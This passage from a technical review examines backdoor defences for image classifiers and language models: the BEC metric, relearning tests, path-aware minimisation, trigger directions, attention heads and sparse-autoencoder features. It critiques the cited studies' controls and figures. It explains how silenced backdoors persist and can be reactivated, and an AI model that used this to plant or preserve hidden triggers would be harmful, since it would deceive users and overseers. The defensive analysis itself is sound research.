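However, BEC can miss a surviving backdoor because it uses only triggered images, and CKA ignores any response to the trigger that is the same for every image. With only the example's two triggered inputs, the formula would give 0/0. BEC works on real networks because a backdoor also changes how triggered images of different classes lie relative to one another. A defence could restore that arrangement but leave the constant response to the trigger. S_DA would then equal S_CA, and the BEC would be 0 even though the backdoor was only silenced.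 Calculating the score on a mixture of clean and triggered images would avoid this.

### What six defences left behind

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested seven attacks and six defences on image classifiers, using two architectures (PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB). They added two attacks and two defences for CLIP, which they evaluated on ImageNet.

Zhu, Liang and Wu plot the BEC values but don't list them. The scores stayed high in many models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero, and they conclude that the backdoors in these models were dormant. Scores were notably high for FST and relatively low for i-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM, the last of which two of the three authors had helped to develop. They suggest that the three low-scoring defences resemble adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to altered images, whereas FST disrupts the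 backdoor mainly by resetting and retraining the final classifier. FST would then be close to the invented defence that changes only the last layer.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that an attacker could reactivate the backdoor in most of the defended models by slightly altering the trigger. The table gives averages over the seven attacks for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | BEC | ASR after the defence | ASR after the backdoor returned |
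|---|---|---|---|
| i-BAU | Relatively low | 6.8% | 84.8% |
| SAU | Relatively low | 2.1% | 91.5% |
| FT-SAM | Relatively low | 4.4% | 96.0% |
| FST | Notably high | 2.4% | 96.5% |

For each attack, they correlated the defended models' BECs with the ASRs of the returned backdoor. They report a strong correlation in most cases and propose BEC as an indicator of how secure a defended model is.

The averages in the table support this only weakly. FT-SAM has a low BEC and FST a high one, yet the backdoor returned almost equally well in both. The average for i-BAU is lower mainly because the returned backdoor reached only 21.8% for the input-aware attack. Without that attack, the average would be 95.3%.

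A correlation across six defences is also fragile, because with so few points two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Some of the points may not concern silenced backdoors. Neural Cleanse, one of the other two defences, left the ASR of four attacks unchanged to two decimal places, presumably because it found no backdoor and did nothing. An unchanged model has a BEC of exactly 1 and an ASR near 100%. Including such models would strengthen the correlation without showing that BEC distinguishes a silenced backdoor from a removed one.

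A more serious problem is that the altered triggers also worked on models that had never had a backdoor.

| | Clean models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where the earlier figures come from, most of the backdoor's apparent return could therefore occur without a backdoor. The 84.8% for i-BAU is no higher than the rate for clean models. Only the difference between the two columns, which ranges from 9 to 31 points, can count as evidence that a defence left some of the backdoor in place.

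Zhu, Liang and Wu answer this objection in their conference presentation by comparing the returned backdoor with a general adversarial pattern that doesn't start from the trigger. They found that the returned backdoor works inside the network much as the original did, while the general pattern works differently. This is useful evidence, but an altered trigger still contains most of the original trigger, so some similarity would exist anyway.

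### Resemblance by descent

A defended model starts from the trojaned model's weights, and most defences change them only moderately, so it will resemble the trojaned model in many ways unrelated to the backdoor. The clean model is trained separately and lacks this inherited resemblance. A BEC above 0 might therefore mean that part of the backdoor survived, or only that the defended model was derived from the trojaned one.

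We can see how large the effect might be by giving each training run an incidental feature. Say the trojaned model has the class feature u, the trigger feature v and a response to dark backgrounds. The clean model has u and a response to which way the object faces. All the features are equally strong and, over a balanced set of images, uncorrelated. CKA is then the number of features that two models share, divided by the square root of the product of their feature counts. A defence deletes v completely and changes nothing else:

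The CKA between the trojaned and clean models is 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41, and the CKA between the trojaned and defended models is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The BEC is therefore (0.82 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.69.

No trace of the trigger feature is left, yet the score is higher than the 0.51 of the model that kept half of it.

Selecting neurons by TAC probably makes the problem worse, because the trojaned model's neurons correspond to those of the defended model but not to those of a separately trained clean model. The selection therefore compares the backdoor neurons with the same neurons after the defence, but with a more or less arbitrary set in the clean model, which lowers S_CA and raises the BEC.

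Neither the definition of BEC nor Zhu, Liang and Wu's analysis based on it controls for the similarity a defended model inherits from the backdoored model it was made from. BEC's correlation with the backdoor's return doesn't show that it measures the backdoor specifically, because a defence that barely changes the weights will leave more of the backdoor and more of everything else.

Several controls are possible:

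- The zero point could be a model that descends from the trojaned one but no longer has the backdoor. In the example above, such a model has the same CKA of 0.82 as the defended one, so the corrected BEC would be 0.
- The investigator could plant the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model. The clean, trojaned and defended models would then all belong to one line of descent.
- A second trojaned model, trained separately with the same backdoor, could replace the defended model's own parent in the comparison. If the defended model resembled this stranger more than a clean model did, descent could not be the reason. This would have to use whole layers, since the neurons would not line up.

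The formula also has a smaller fault. Zhu, Liang and Wu give the BEC's range as 0 to 1, but it can be negative. If a defence in the four-input example removed v and introduced a new, unrelated feature of the same strength, the defended model's CKA with the trojaned one would be 0.5, less than the clean model's 0.71, and the BEC would be −0.71. The score varies most in layers where the clean and trojaned models are almost identical, because the denominator is close to zero. With an S_CA of 0.98, an S_DA of 0.99 gives a score of 0.5, while an S_DA of 0.95 gives −1.5. An average over layers can therefore depend heavily on the layers where the backdoor has the least effect.

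### How quickly a model relearns the backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) approached the same question through behaviour. They briefly retrained defended models on data that included a few triggered images and measured how far the ASR rose. A clean model should learn very little from so few examples, so a defended model that learns much more must have started with something the clean model lacks.

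Min and colleagues tested four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a clean-label attack) against five defences. The defences were i-BAU, FT-SAM, FST, ANP (which prunes neurons) and BTI-DBF (which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it). All five had brought the ASR very low, but quickly lost much of that protection when the models were retrained. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. Clean models kept a low ASR under the same retraining across the datasets and architectures tested.

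As a second comparison, they used exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the trojaned model on triggered images with their correct labels. Few real defenders could do this, but it produces a model with the same ancestry as the others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, retraining raised this model's average ASR only from 1.3% to 2.2%, so descent from a trojaned model is not enough to make the backdoor come back.

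Exact purification is an imperfect control, because the model has been trained on triggered images with correct labels and might resist relearning for that reason. It could have learned to counteract its response to the trigger without losing the response. The clean models had no such training and also resisted, so each control partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Together, they give much stronger evidence of leftover backdoors than BEC does. Testing a clean model that had been through the same defence would also help, by showing whether the defence itself makes a network learn faster.

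Min and colleagues also brought the backdoor back by altering the inputs, without changing the defended models' weights, raising the ASR by 66 points on average. Clean models were largely unaffected this time, partly because the test penalised anything that fooled an exactly purified model. They added this penalty after the first version of the test fooled clean models too. The result still shows that some altered inputs can distinguish defended models from clean ones, and the test did this better than the one by Zhu, Liang and Wu.

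The relearning test and BEC do not always identify the same defence as best. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relearning test on BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted. SAU had one of the lower BECs, so a relatively low BEC evidently doesn't mean a model is safe to retrain.

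### Distance from the trojaned weights

To find out why exact purification held and the other defences didn't, Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the trojaned and defended ones. They mixed the two sets of weights,

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_trojaned + t · W_defended,

and measured the ASR as t went from 0 to 1. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below about 2% until t fell below 0.2, when over 80% of the mixture came from the trojaned model. With the other defences, it had already climbed above 20% in mixtures where t was below 0.5. Those defences had stopped at a point where the ASR was low but the trojaned behaviour was still nearby, so a little retraining could take the model back.

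This suggested a repair, which Min and colleagues call path-aware minimisation (PAM). It fine-tunes the model on clean images and on correctly labelled images containing a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF. Before each update, PAM moves the weights a set distance back towards the trojaned model, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. The model therefore has to give correct answers even when its weights are partway back to their trojaned state. BTI-DBF without this backward step failed the relearning test, so the step probably accounts for most of the improvement.

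The following results are for models with 5% poisoned training data. The averages cover four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets.

| | ASR after relearning, exact purification | ASR after relearning, PAM | Worst attack for PAM | Clean accuracy lost with PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.3% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 1.8 points |
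| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.3 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 4.9 points |

PAM comes close to exact purification without needing the real trigger, though on the harder datasets it loses more accuracy than the "around 2%" that Min and colleagues mention. They also used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. They suggest choosing the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed level, which requires no knowledge of the attack. Larger steps both moved the model further from the trojaned one and made the backdoor harder to relearn, so the evidence for the distance explanation goes beyond a comparison of finished models.

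*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* argues that because PAM depends on BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, it should work poorly where BTI-DBF can't recover the trigger, especially for attacks that entangle backdoor features with ordinary ones. The paper treats planting and removing a backdoor as successive learning tasks. Networks are known to forget an old task most thoroughly when the new one closely resembles it. To erase a backdoor completely, the corrective training must therefore closely match the backdoor task, and to preserve accuracy it must interfere as little as possible with the ordinary task.

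This condition explains the earlier results fairly well. Exact purification trains on the real trigger, so the match is as close as possible. Adversarial training uses patterns that may or may not resemble the trigger. Plain fine-tuning on clean images doesn't involve the trigger, and resetting the final classifier does little to make the earlier layers stop responding to it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* proposes BI-BAU, which searches for changes to clean images that imitate the backdoor's features while keeping the image's main content. The paper reports that BI-BAU keeps the ASR low after attempts to restore the backdoor, including for the entangled attacks.

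A defence's success also depends on which clean images the defender uses. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compared sources of clean data and found that images from the model's own training distribution preserve accuracy well but may fail to eliminate the backdoor. One likely reason is that the trojaned model already classifies such images correctly, so they change its weights only slightly. The paper proposes using the suspect model to transform the available images so that they better fit the features the model has learned.

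### Larger models and stand-in backdoors

Relearning tests have since been extended to models that generate text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied fine-pruning, CLP and its own method, OrthoPurify, to backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. OrthoPurify removes certain directions from the model's weights instead of deleting neurons. After further training with as few as 50 poisoned examples, the ASR was high again in the pruned models but rose much more slowly in those treated with OrthoPurify. The paper concludes that pruning suppresses the backdoor without removing its basis, and that after OrthoPurify an attacker has to rebuild it from scratch.

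That comparison includes a trojaned model with no defence but no clean LLaVA, and a clean model was the control that made the image experiments convincing. If 50 examples are enough to teach a clean LLaVA the same backdoor, the rapid rise after pruning would not be evidence that pruning left any of the original backdoor behind. The slower rise with OrthoPurify does show that the defences differ, but judging how close OrthoPurify comes to complete removal would require comparing it with a clean model.

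All these tests require the trigger, which a defender usually lacks. The defender can instead plant a second, known backdoor in the suspect model, hoping that training the model to learn it, or to learn and then unlearn it, will displace the hidden one. The defender can at least measure what happens to the known backdoor.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this on a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI search system. In one version, the known backdoor sent every triggered query to a single document. It worked on 100% of the test pairs after planting and on 0% after removal. These results would have looked perfect to the defender, but the original backdoor persisted.

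In language-model agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that planting a second backdoor often displaces the first. Among 100 pairs in which the second backdoor took hold, the first disappeared in 56, persisted fully in 15, persisted partly in 10, and was classed as rerouted in 19. Neither the type of trigger nor the extent of the fine-tuning clearly separated the successes from the failures. These outcomes were judged from the agents' behaviour, so some of the 56 backdoors that disappeared may only have been silenced.

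## Tracing a backdoor through directions and sparse features

Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors more reliably by training against the whole shift in a layer's activations than by pruning the neurons that moved most. This can happen when a trigger shifts many neurons slightly. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons that vary independently, and the trigger raises each one by a fifth of its standard deviation. No single neuron looks unusual, but the trigger shifts an image's activations by 0.2 × √768, or about 5.5 standard deviations, along the direction in which all the neurons rise together. Pruning a fifth of the neurons still leaves a shift of about 5.0 standard deviations.

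A direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the activation along it is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Directions suit transformers particularly well. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every block reads from these vectors through linear maps and adds its output back. This design does not by itself give individual coordinates a meaning, and a large model can store more features than it has coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap.

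A direction that responds to the trigger may not cause the backdoor behaviour, just as an active neuron may not, so researchers test it by intervening. In ablation, they remove the direction from the model's activations on triggered inputs to see whether the backdoor needs it. In steering, they add the direction to the activations on clean inputs to see whether it is enough to produce the attacker's behaviour. As with single neurons, ablation can miss directions that duplicate each other.

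### Trigger directions in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, all with dirty-label backdoors. The classifiers are transformers that split an image into patches and add one token to gather information from them. The final classification step uses only this token.

The direction is easy to find when the trigger is known. For each layer l, they averaged the change the trigger causes in the layer's activations. The result is a vector r_l of every neuron's signed TAC. They calculated one version for the summary token and another for all tokens together. For each model, they chose the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer.

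They also took the direction out of the weights. Each matrix W that writes into the residual stream became

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. After this change, those matrices can no longer write anything along r̂. The results below cover the 33 models with an initial ASR of at least 90%, and the steering columns use all tokens.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All 33 models |
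|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean images sent to the target class by adding the direction | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Triggered images classified correctly after subtracting it | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| ASR after removing it from the weights | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Triggered images classified correctly after removing it from the weights | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
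| Clean accuracy, before and after removal from the weights | 95.4%, 93.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% | 70.7%, 70.4% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

Steering only the summary token worked less well. It sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class and corrected 21.3% of triggered ones. Removing the direction from the weights brought the ASR below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training data poisoned, that attack still had an ASR of 53.9%.

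The low success rates make the removal look cleaner than it was. The study's appendix gives precision and recall, apparently for the target class alone. Recall is the share of that class's images that the model identifies. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, removing the direction cut recall from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP, an attack that coarsens the image's colours. A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero even if the backdoor is intact. The loss barely changes overall accuracy, because the target is one class in a hundred.

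Like NSR, the average difference in later layers partly reflects the change in predicted class, so removing the whole vector removes evidence for the target class along with the trigger. The share of triggered images that regain their correct label is therefore a better measure than ASR. In the same setting, this share reached 80.7% for BadNets, close to the clean accuracy of 81.8%, but only 55.7% for TrojanNN. Part of TrojanNN's gap arises because the trigger covers some of the image. A useful control would be to compute the direction separating clean target-class images from other clean images and remove it from r_l before intervening.

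### Where the direction appears

When Karayalçin and colleagues steered one layer at a time, the layer at which steering began to work depended on the kind of trigger. Adding the all-token direction in the earliest layers gave high success rates for triggers with a fixed pattern (BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended). A fixed vector did not achieve this in those layers for WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, whose triggers vary from image to image.

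That early success is less informative than it looks. A vision transformer turns patches into tokens through a linear map, so adding the average difference near the input is nearly the same as pasting an averaged trigger onto the picture, which we would expect to activate the backdoor.

The summary token is more revealing because it doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Steering it had almost no effect in early layers, then became effective over the space of two or three layers. For SSBA, which gives each image its own faint trigger, this change came around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the summary token earlier than the fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a faint distortion spread over the whole image within any patch, whereas a fixed pattern requires it to look for different things in different places.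 Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, gave similar results for BadNets and WaNet.

The difference between triggers matters for defences that train on adversarial examples. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for small changes that would make the backdoored models misclassify clean images, and compared the resulting shift in activations with the trigger direction. In layer 7 of the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, the cosine similarity for images that ended up classified as the target class averaged 0.84 with BPP and 0.72 with WaNet, but 0.08 with BadNets. Evidently, a search limited to small changes can find the direction of a faint trigger but miss that of a visible patch. Training on such examples would therefore activate the BPP backdoor but have little effect on the BadNets one.

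Searches that started from triggered images did move against the trigger direction in late layers for all the attacks, but most of the images did not return to their original class. Some of this movement probably reflects the loss of target-class evidence, as before.

They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights, without the trigger or any images. For each class, the method multiplies the classifier's weights by the output matrices of the early layers and sums the unusually large products to get a score. A shortcut from the trigger to the target class should make that class's score an outlier. The target class stood out under many settings for WaNet and BPP, was borderline for SSBA, and did not stand out at all for TrojanNN. The check takes about a minute, but a defender has to choose the threshold and the number of layers in advance, and an attacker who controls training could evade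 it. For the visible patches, the trigger direction is still useful only for diagnosis.

### Attention heads in language models

Much of the work on tracing backdoors in language models has focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found heads in backdoored models that direct far more attention to trigger words than heads in clean models do. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that a trigger makes certain heads' attention patterns highly consistent, and the published version uses the unusual similarity between heads to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger.

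A head can attend to a trigger without affecting the answer, so an intervention is needed to test whether its attention matters. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made one head attend evenly to all preceding tokens, which keeps information flowing but removes the head's selectivity. Doing this to single heads in the most sensitive layers lowered the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger. The reductions from different heads can't be added up, because if two heads pass the signal along in sequence, disrupting either one breaks the chain and the same loss would be counted twice.

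*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors causally in fine-tuned language models. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), the method scores each attention head by the average effect of ablating it on the backdoored output, then combines the important heads into one "backdoor vector". Adding this vector strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

A forum post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the ablation and steering results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat but questioned how to interpret them. If the backdoor makes a model refuse with a fixed sentence, and the attack success rate counts only that exact sentence, an intervention can slightly reword the refusal and be counted as a cure even though the model still refuses. Image classifiers don't have this problem because a class label has no paraphrases.

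The Gaperon models avoid this difficulty because their developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining that make an English text continue in French or German, and a program can identify the language however the text is worded. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* copied activations between runs to find the attention heads that process the trigger, and compared them with the heads that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index of the two lists was 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes, so if the lists are equally long, they share roughly 30% to 60% of their heads. The backdoor therefore partly uses heads that the model needs for ordinary French and German, and a defence that disables those heads would damage the model's ordinary use of these languages as well as the backdoor.

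### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Heads and single directions are still coarse units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's activations into smaller ones without requiring a list of features in advance. It is a separate network that turns an activation vector r into a longer vector z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds r:

z = σ(W_enc(r − b)), r ≈ W_dec z + b,

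where σ keeps only the stronger responses and b is a constant. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the original layer.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. Without the translation requests as a control, a feature for French would look like a feature for the trigger.

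Detection was easy, but control depended on where the feature came from. Layer 15 of the larger model had features with a perfect F1 score in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Steering with the best French feature from the residual stream made 89% of untriggered prompts continue in French, against 2% for the other two sites. In one attention SAE with a perfect detector, steering worked on only 1% of prompts and ablation had no effect.

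In the strongest French run, ablating the selected residual features cut the switch rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In a comparable German run, the rate fell from 92% to 0%. Yet in the layer-by-layer tests, steering towards German never succeeded more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German for one added direction to produce it. Their own results make it doubtful that this is the whole explanation, because an SAE trained without any triggered text contained a German feature that worked on 93% of prompts. A single feature can evidently push the model into German, but the features that detect the trigger do not.

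Attribution can be misleading in the last layer. A gradient method marked the layer's top French features as drivers of the output, but steering with them never succeeded more than 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the switching rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. By that stage, the features seem to reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined.

An intervention may also fail because of the SAE. Another SAE design produced equally perfect French detectors in layer 15, but steering with them succeeded only 2% of the time. SAEs trained without triggered text often failed to preserve the backdoor when reconstructing the activations. The switching rate fell to 16% for French and 0% for German before any features were ablated. Antoun and colleagues exclude such cases. Without that exclusion, the effect of poor reconstruction would be attributed to the ablation.

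### The trigger, the weights and their interaction

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to explain why some defences stop dirty-label backdoors but not clean-label ones, while others do the reverse. They fine-tuned backdoors into three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) with three datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a phrase and a writing style). Using both dirty and clean labels for each combination gave 54 settings.

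Their starting point is the grid of clean and trojaned models on clean and triggered inputs. In each of the four cells, they measure the margin g, the model's raw score for the target class minus its score for the true one. Write C for the clean model, T for the trojaned one, x for a clean input and x′ for the same input with the trigger. The total change, g(T, x′) − g(C, x), is the sum of three effects:

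trigger effect = g(C, x′) − g(C, x)
weight effect = g(T, x) − g(C, x)
interaction = [g(T, x′) − g(T, x)] − [g(C, x′) − g(C, x)].

The trigger effect is the change that the added text causes in any model. The weight effect is the change that poisoned training causes without the trigger. The interaction is the change that requires both. The dirty-label attacks gave these margins for Gemma on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics.

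| Trigger | Total | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | +27.1 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | +18.7 | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | +15.4 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 (89.1%) |

A high interaction share nearly follows from the definition of a backdoor, since neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights should have much effect alone. The same is true for clean-label attacks. The decomposition is useful for checking that the backdoor works as intended, but finding which features produce the interaction is harder.

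### Four roles for a feature

To connect features to the margin, Zeng and colleagues calculate the contribution of feature i as

zᵢ · (dᵢ · u),

where zᵢ is its activation, dᵢ its direction, and u the output weights of the target class minus those of the true class. This is the same kind of sum as the one for neurons in a classifier's penultimate layer. It treats the feature as feeding straight into the output, which leaves out anything that later layers do with it.

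They rank features by how much this contribution changes between the clean model on clean inputs and the trojaned model on triggered inputs. They keep the 30 features at each end of the ranking and sort them into four roles by average activation. One example of each role, from Gemma on AG News, shows how the roles differ.

| Role | C, clean input | C, triggered input | T, clean input | T, triggered input | Change in margin |
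|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The interaction feature is nearly inactive until the trojaned model receives an input containing the trigger. Its activation then rises by 13.6 and adds 4.34 to the margin, or about 0.32 per unit of activation. The suppressed feature normally supports the true class, but in that case it switches off, which raises the margin by 5.47. Poisoned training raises the weight-modified feature's activation with or without the trigger.

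An interaction feature must be more than twice as active in the last cell as in any other cell, after a small floor is added to each of the other cells' activations. In the example, the floor is 0.5, so the threshold is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, and 14.1 is well above it. Features that fit none of the other three rules are labelled "mixed".

The mixed feature in the table shows a problem with this scheme. Its activation hardly varies across the first three cells, then nearly doubles when the trojaned model receives the trigger. Applying the interaction formula to the activations themselves gives 52.9 − 28.7 − 26.1 + 27.6 = 25.7, almost twice the interaction feature's 13.8. It isn't labelled an interaction feature because its ordinary activity is high, which raises the threshold to about 64. Lowering the required ratio from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the threshold to about 48 and change the feature's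 role. So the distinction between interaction and mixed features depends mainly on whether a feature is also active in ordinary use. That is sensible to measure, but it isn't a difference in how the feature responds to the trigger.

### Why defences might split by attack type

Zeng and colleagues tested four defences. BEEAR looks for a shift in the model's internal embeddings that produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to resist that shift. CRoW trains for consistency between successive layers. RepGuard tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, and DeCE changes the training loss. The table gives the average remaining ASR over nine dirty-label and nine clean-label settings per model.

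| Defence | Llama: dirty, clean | Gemma: dirty, clean | Qwen: dirty, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3%, 90.2% | 13.9%, 87.0% | 10.6%, 84.7% |
| CRoW | 15.6%, 90.6% | 13.3%, 87.6% | 10.1%, 85.2% |
| RepGuard | 91.7%, 30.6% | 87.4%, 26.8% | 84.8%, 22.4% |
| DeCE | 59.9%, 63.3% | 56.4%, 60.6% | 51.8%, 57.5% |

They attribute this to the two kinds of attack using different features. The counts below are out of 60 and are listed in the order rare-token, phrase and style trigger.

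| Role | Gemma, AG News: dirty | Gemma, AG News: clean | All models and datasets: dirty | All models and datasets: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 35, 27, 29 | 10, 12, 16 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 14, 19, 9 | 6, 14, 13 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 10, 9, 13 | 26, 25, 23 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 1, 5, 9 | 18, 9, 8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

On this account, BEEAR and CRoW succeed against dirty-label attacks because the model encodes those backdoors in isolated features with little other function. Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class, so the model learns the trigger alongside the class's real features and the two become entangled. Defences that reshape the model's representations, such as RepGuard and DeCE, should then work better against clean-label attacks.

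The paper's main text compares feature counts for Gemma on one dataset with defence results for Llama, which would be weak evidence by itself. The appendices show that interaction features are the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings and mixed features the largest in all 27 clean-label settings, including those for Llama. The claim about weight-modified features is less well supported. In the style attack on AG News, there are 9 such features with dirty labels and 8 with clean ones, and most of the overall increase comes from Gemma. On Qwen, their shares are 6.3% and 6.6%.

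DeCE doesn't fit the explanation. Zeng and colleagues group it with RepGuard as better suited to entangled features, but on all three models DeCE left clean-label attacks with a slightly higher ASR than dirty-label ones.

The counts also don't closely track how well the defences work. For Qwen, the dirty-label phrase attack on SST-2 (a set of film reviews) had 22 interaction features, and BEEAR reduced its ASR to 7.8%. The clean-label style attack on LLM-LAT (a set of safety-related requests) had 18, and BEEAR left its ASR at 89.2%. The counts differ by only four features out of 60, while the ASRs differ by 81 points. A plain count may be the wrong summary, since one feature can contribute seven times as much to the margin as another. Adding up the contributions by role would be a fairer test.

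### Discrepancies in the reported numbers

The tables also contain discrepancies that weaken the evidence for the explanation. The "no defence" rows are identical for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which is implausible for separately trained models. They also differ from the starting values elsewhere in the paper. For Llama's dirty-label rare-token attack on LLM-LAT, the starting value is 82.4% in one table and 61.2% in another. The value with RepGuard was 80.4%, so RepGuard either had almost no effect or made the backdoor much stronger, depending on which table is correct.

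Zeng and colleagues varied the thresholds and the number of features to show that the pattern is stable, and dirty-label attacks do have a larger share of interaction features in every row. However, the gap on Gemma is 31 percentage points at the settings used for the main results, but between about 10 and 21 points at the other fifteen combinations of thresholds.

Some of Llama's figures can't be right as printed. With 20 features on each side, interaction features make up 80.8% of the dirty-label total, or about 291 features over nine settings. With 30 on each side, the number falls to 258, although the longer list should include everything on the shorter one. Raising the activation floor from 0 to 1 should make it harder for a feature to count as an interaction feature, but the share of these features in dirty-label attacks rises from 37.6% to 95.9%.

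One possible explanation is that the interaction and mixed columns were swapped in Llama's dirty-label rows. At the strictest thresholds, almost nothing can satisfy the rule, so nearly everything should be classed as mixed. The clean-label row fits this, with 0.0% interaction and 98.5% mixed, but the dirty-label row has 98.7% interaction and 0.4% mixed. If the columns were swapped, correcting them would largely remove the difference between the two attack types for Llama. This is only a guess, and Gemma's figures don't fit it. Checking the activations of the individual features would settle the question.

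### Clamping suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues support their account with an intervention that they call clamping. While the model runs, they replace the activations of a chosen set S of features with reference values from another model:

r′ = r + Σ (zᵢ from the reference − zᵢ) · dᵢ, summed over the features in S.

The change affects only the selected directions, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. This avoids the problem that Antoun and colleagues had to exclude. The reference is either the public model before fine-tuning or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The table shows their average results, calculated in the same way as for the four defences.

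| Reference for clamping | Llama: dirty, clean | Gemma: dirty, clean | Qwen: dirty, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 5.6%, 7.1% | 4.1%, 9.7% | 6.0%, 4.5% |
| Clean fine-tuned model | 3.5%, 5.1% | 3.3%, 2.9% | 3.9%, 3.1% |

The highest single result was 28.2% with the base model and 15.4% with the clean fine-tuned one. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within two or three points of a clean model's. These averages are far better than those of any of the four defences, and they show that controlling a limited set of SAE features is enough to suppress most of these backdoors.

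Clamping is less impressive as a practical defence. A defender who already has a clean model fine-tuned for the task could use that model instead. The base-model version avoids this objection, but Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger couldn't measure ASR in order to minimise it.

Choosing the features may also be harder in practice. The method compares each feature's average activation on incoming inputs with its average on known clean ones, and selects the features whose averages differ most relative to their normal spread. In the earlier example, the interaction feature's activation rises from 0.4 to 14.1 in the trojaned model when the trigger is present. If only one input in a hundred carried the trigger, the feature's average would rise by about 0.14, which ordinary variation in the inputs could easily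 hide.

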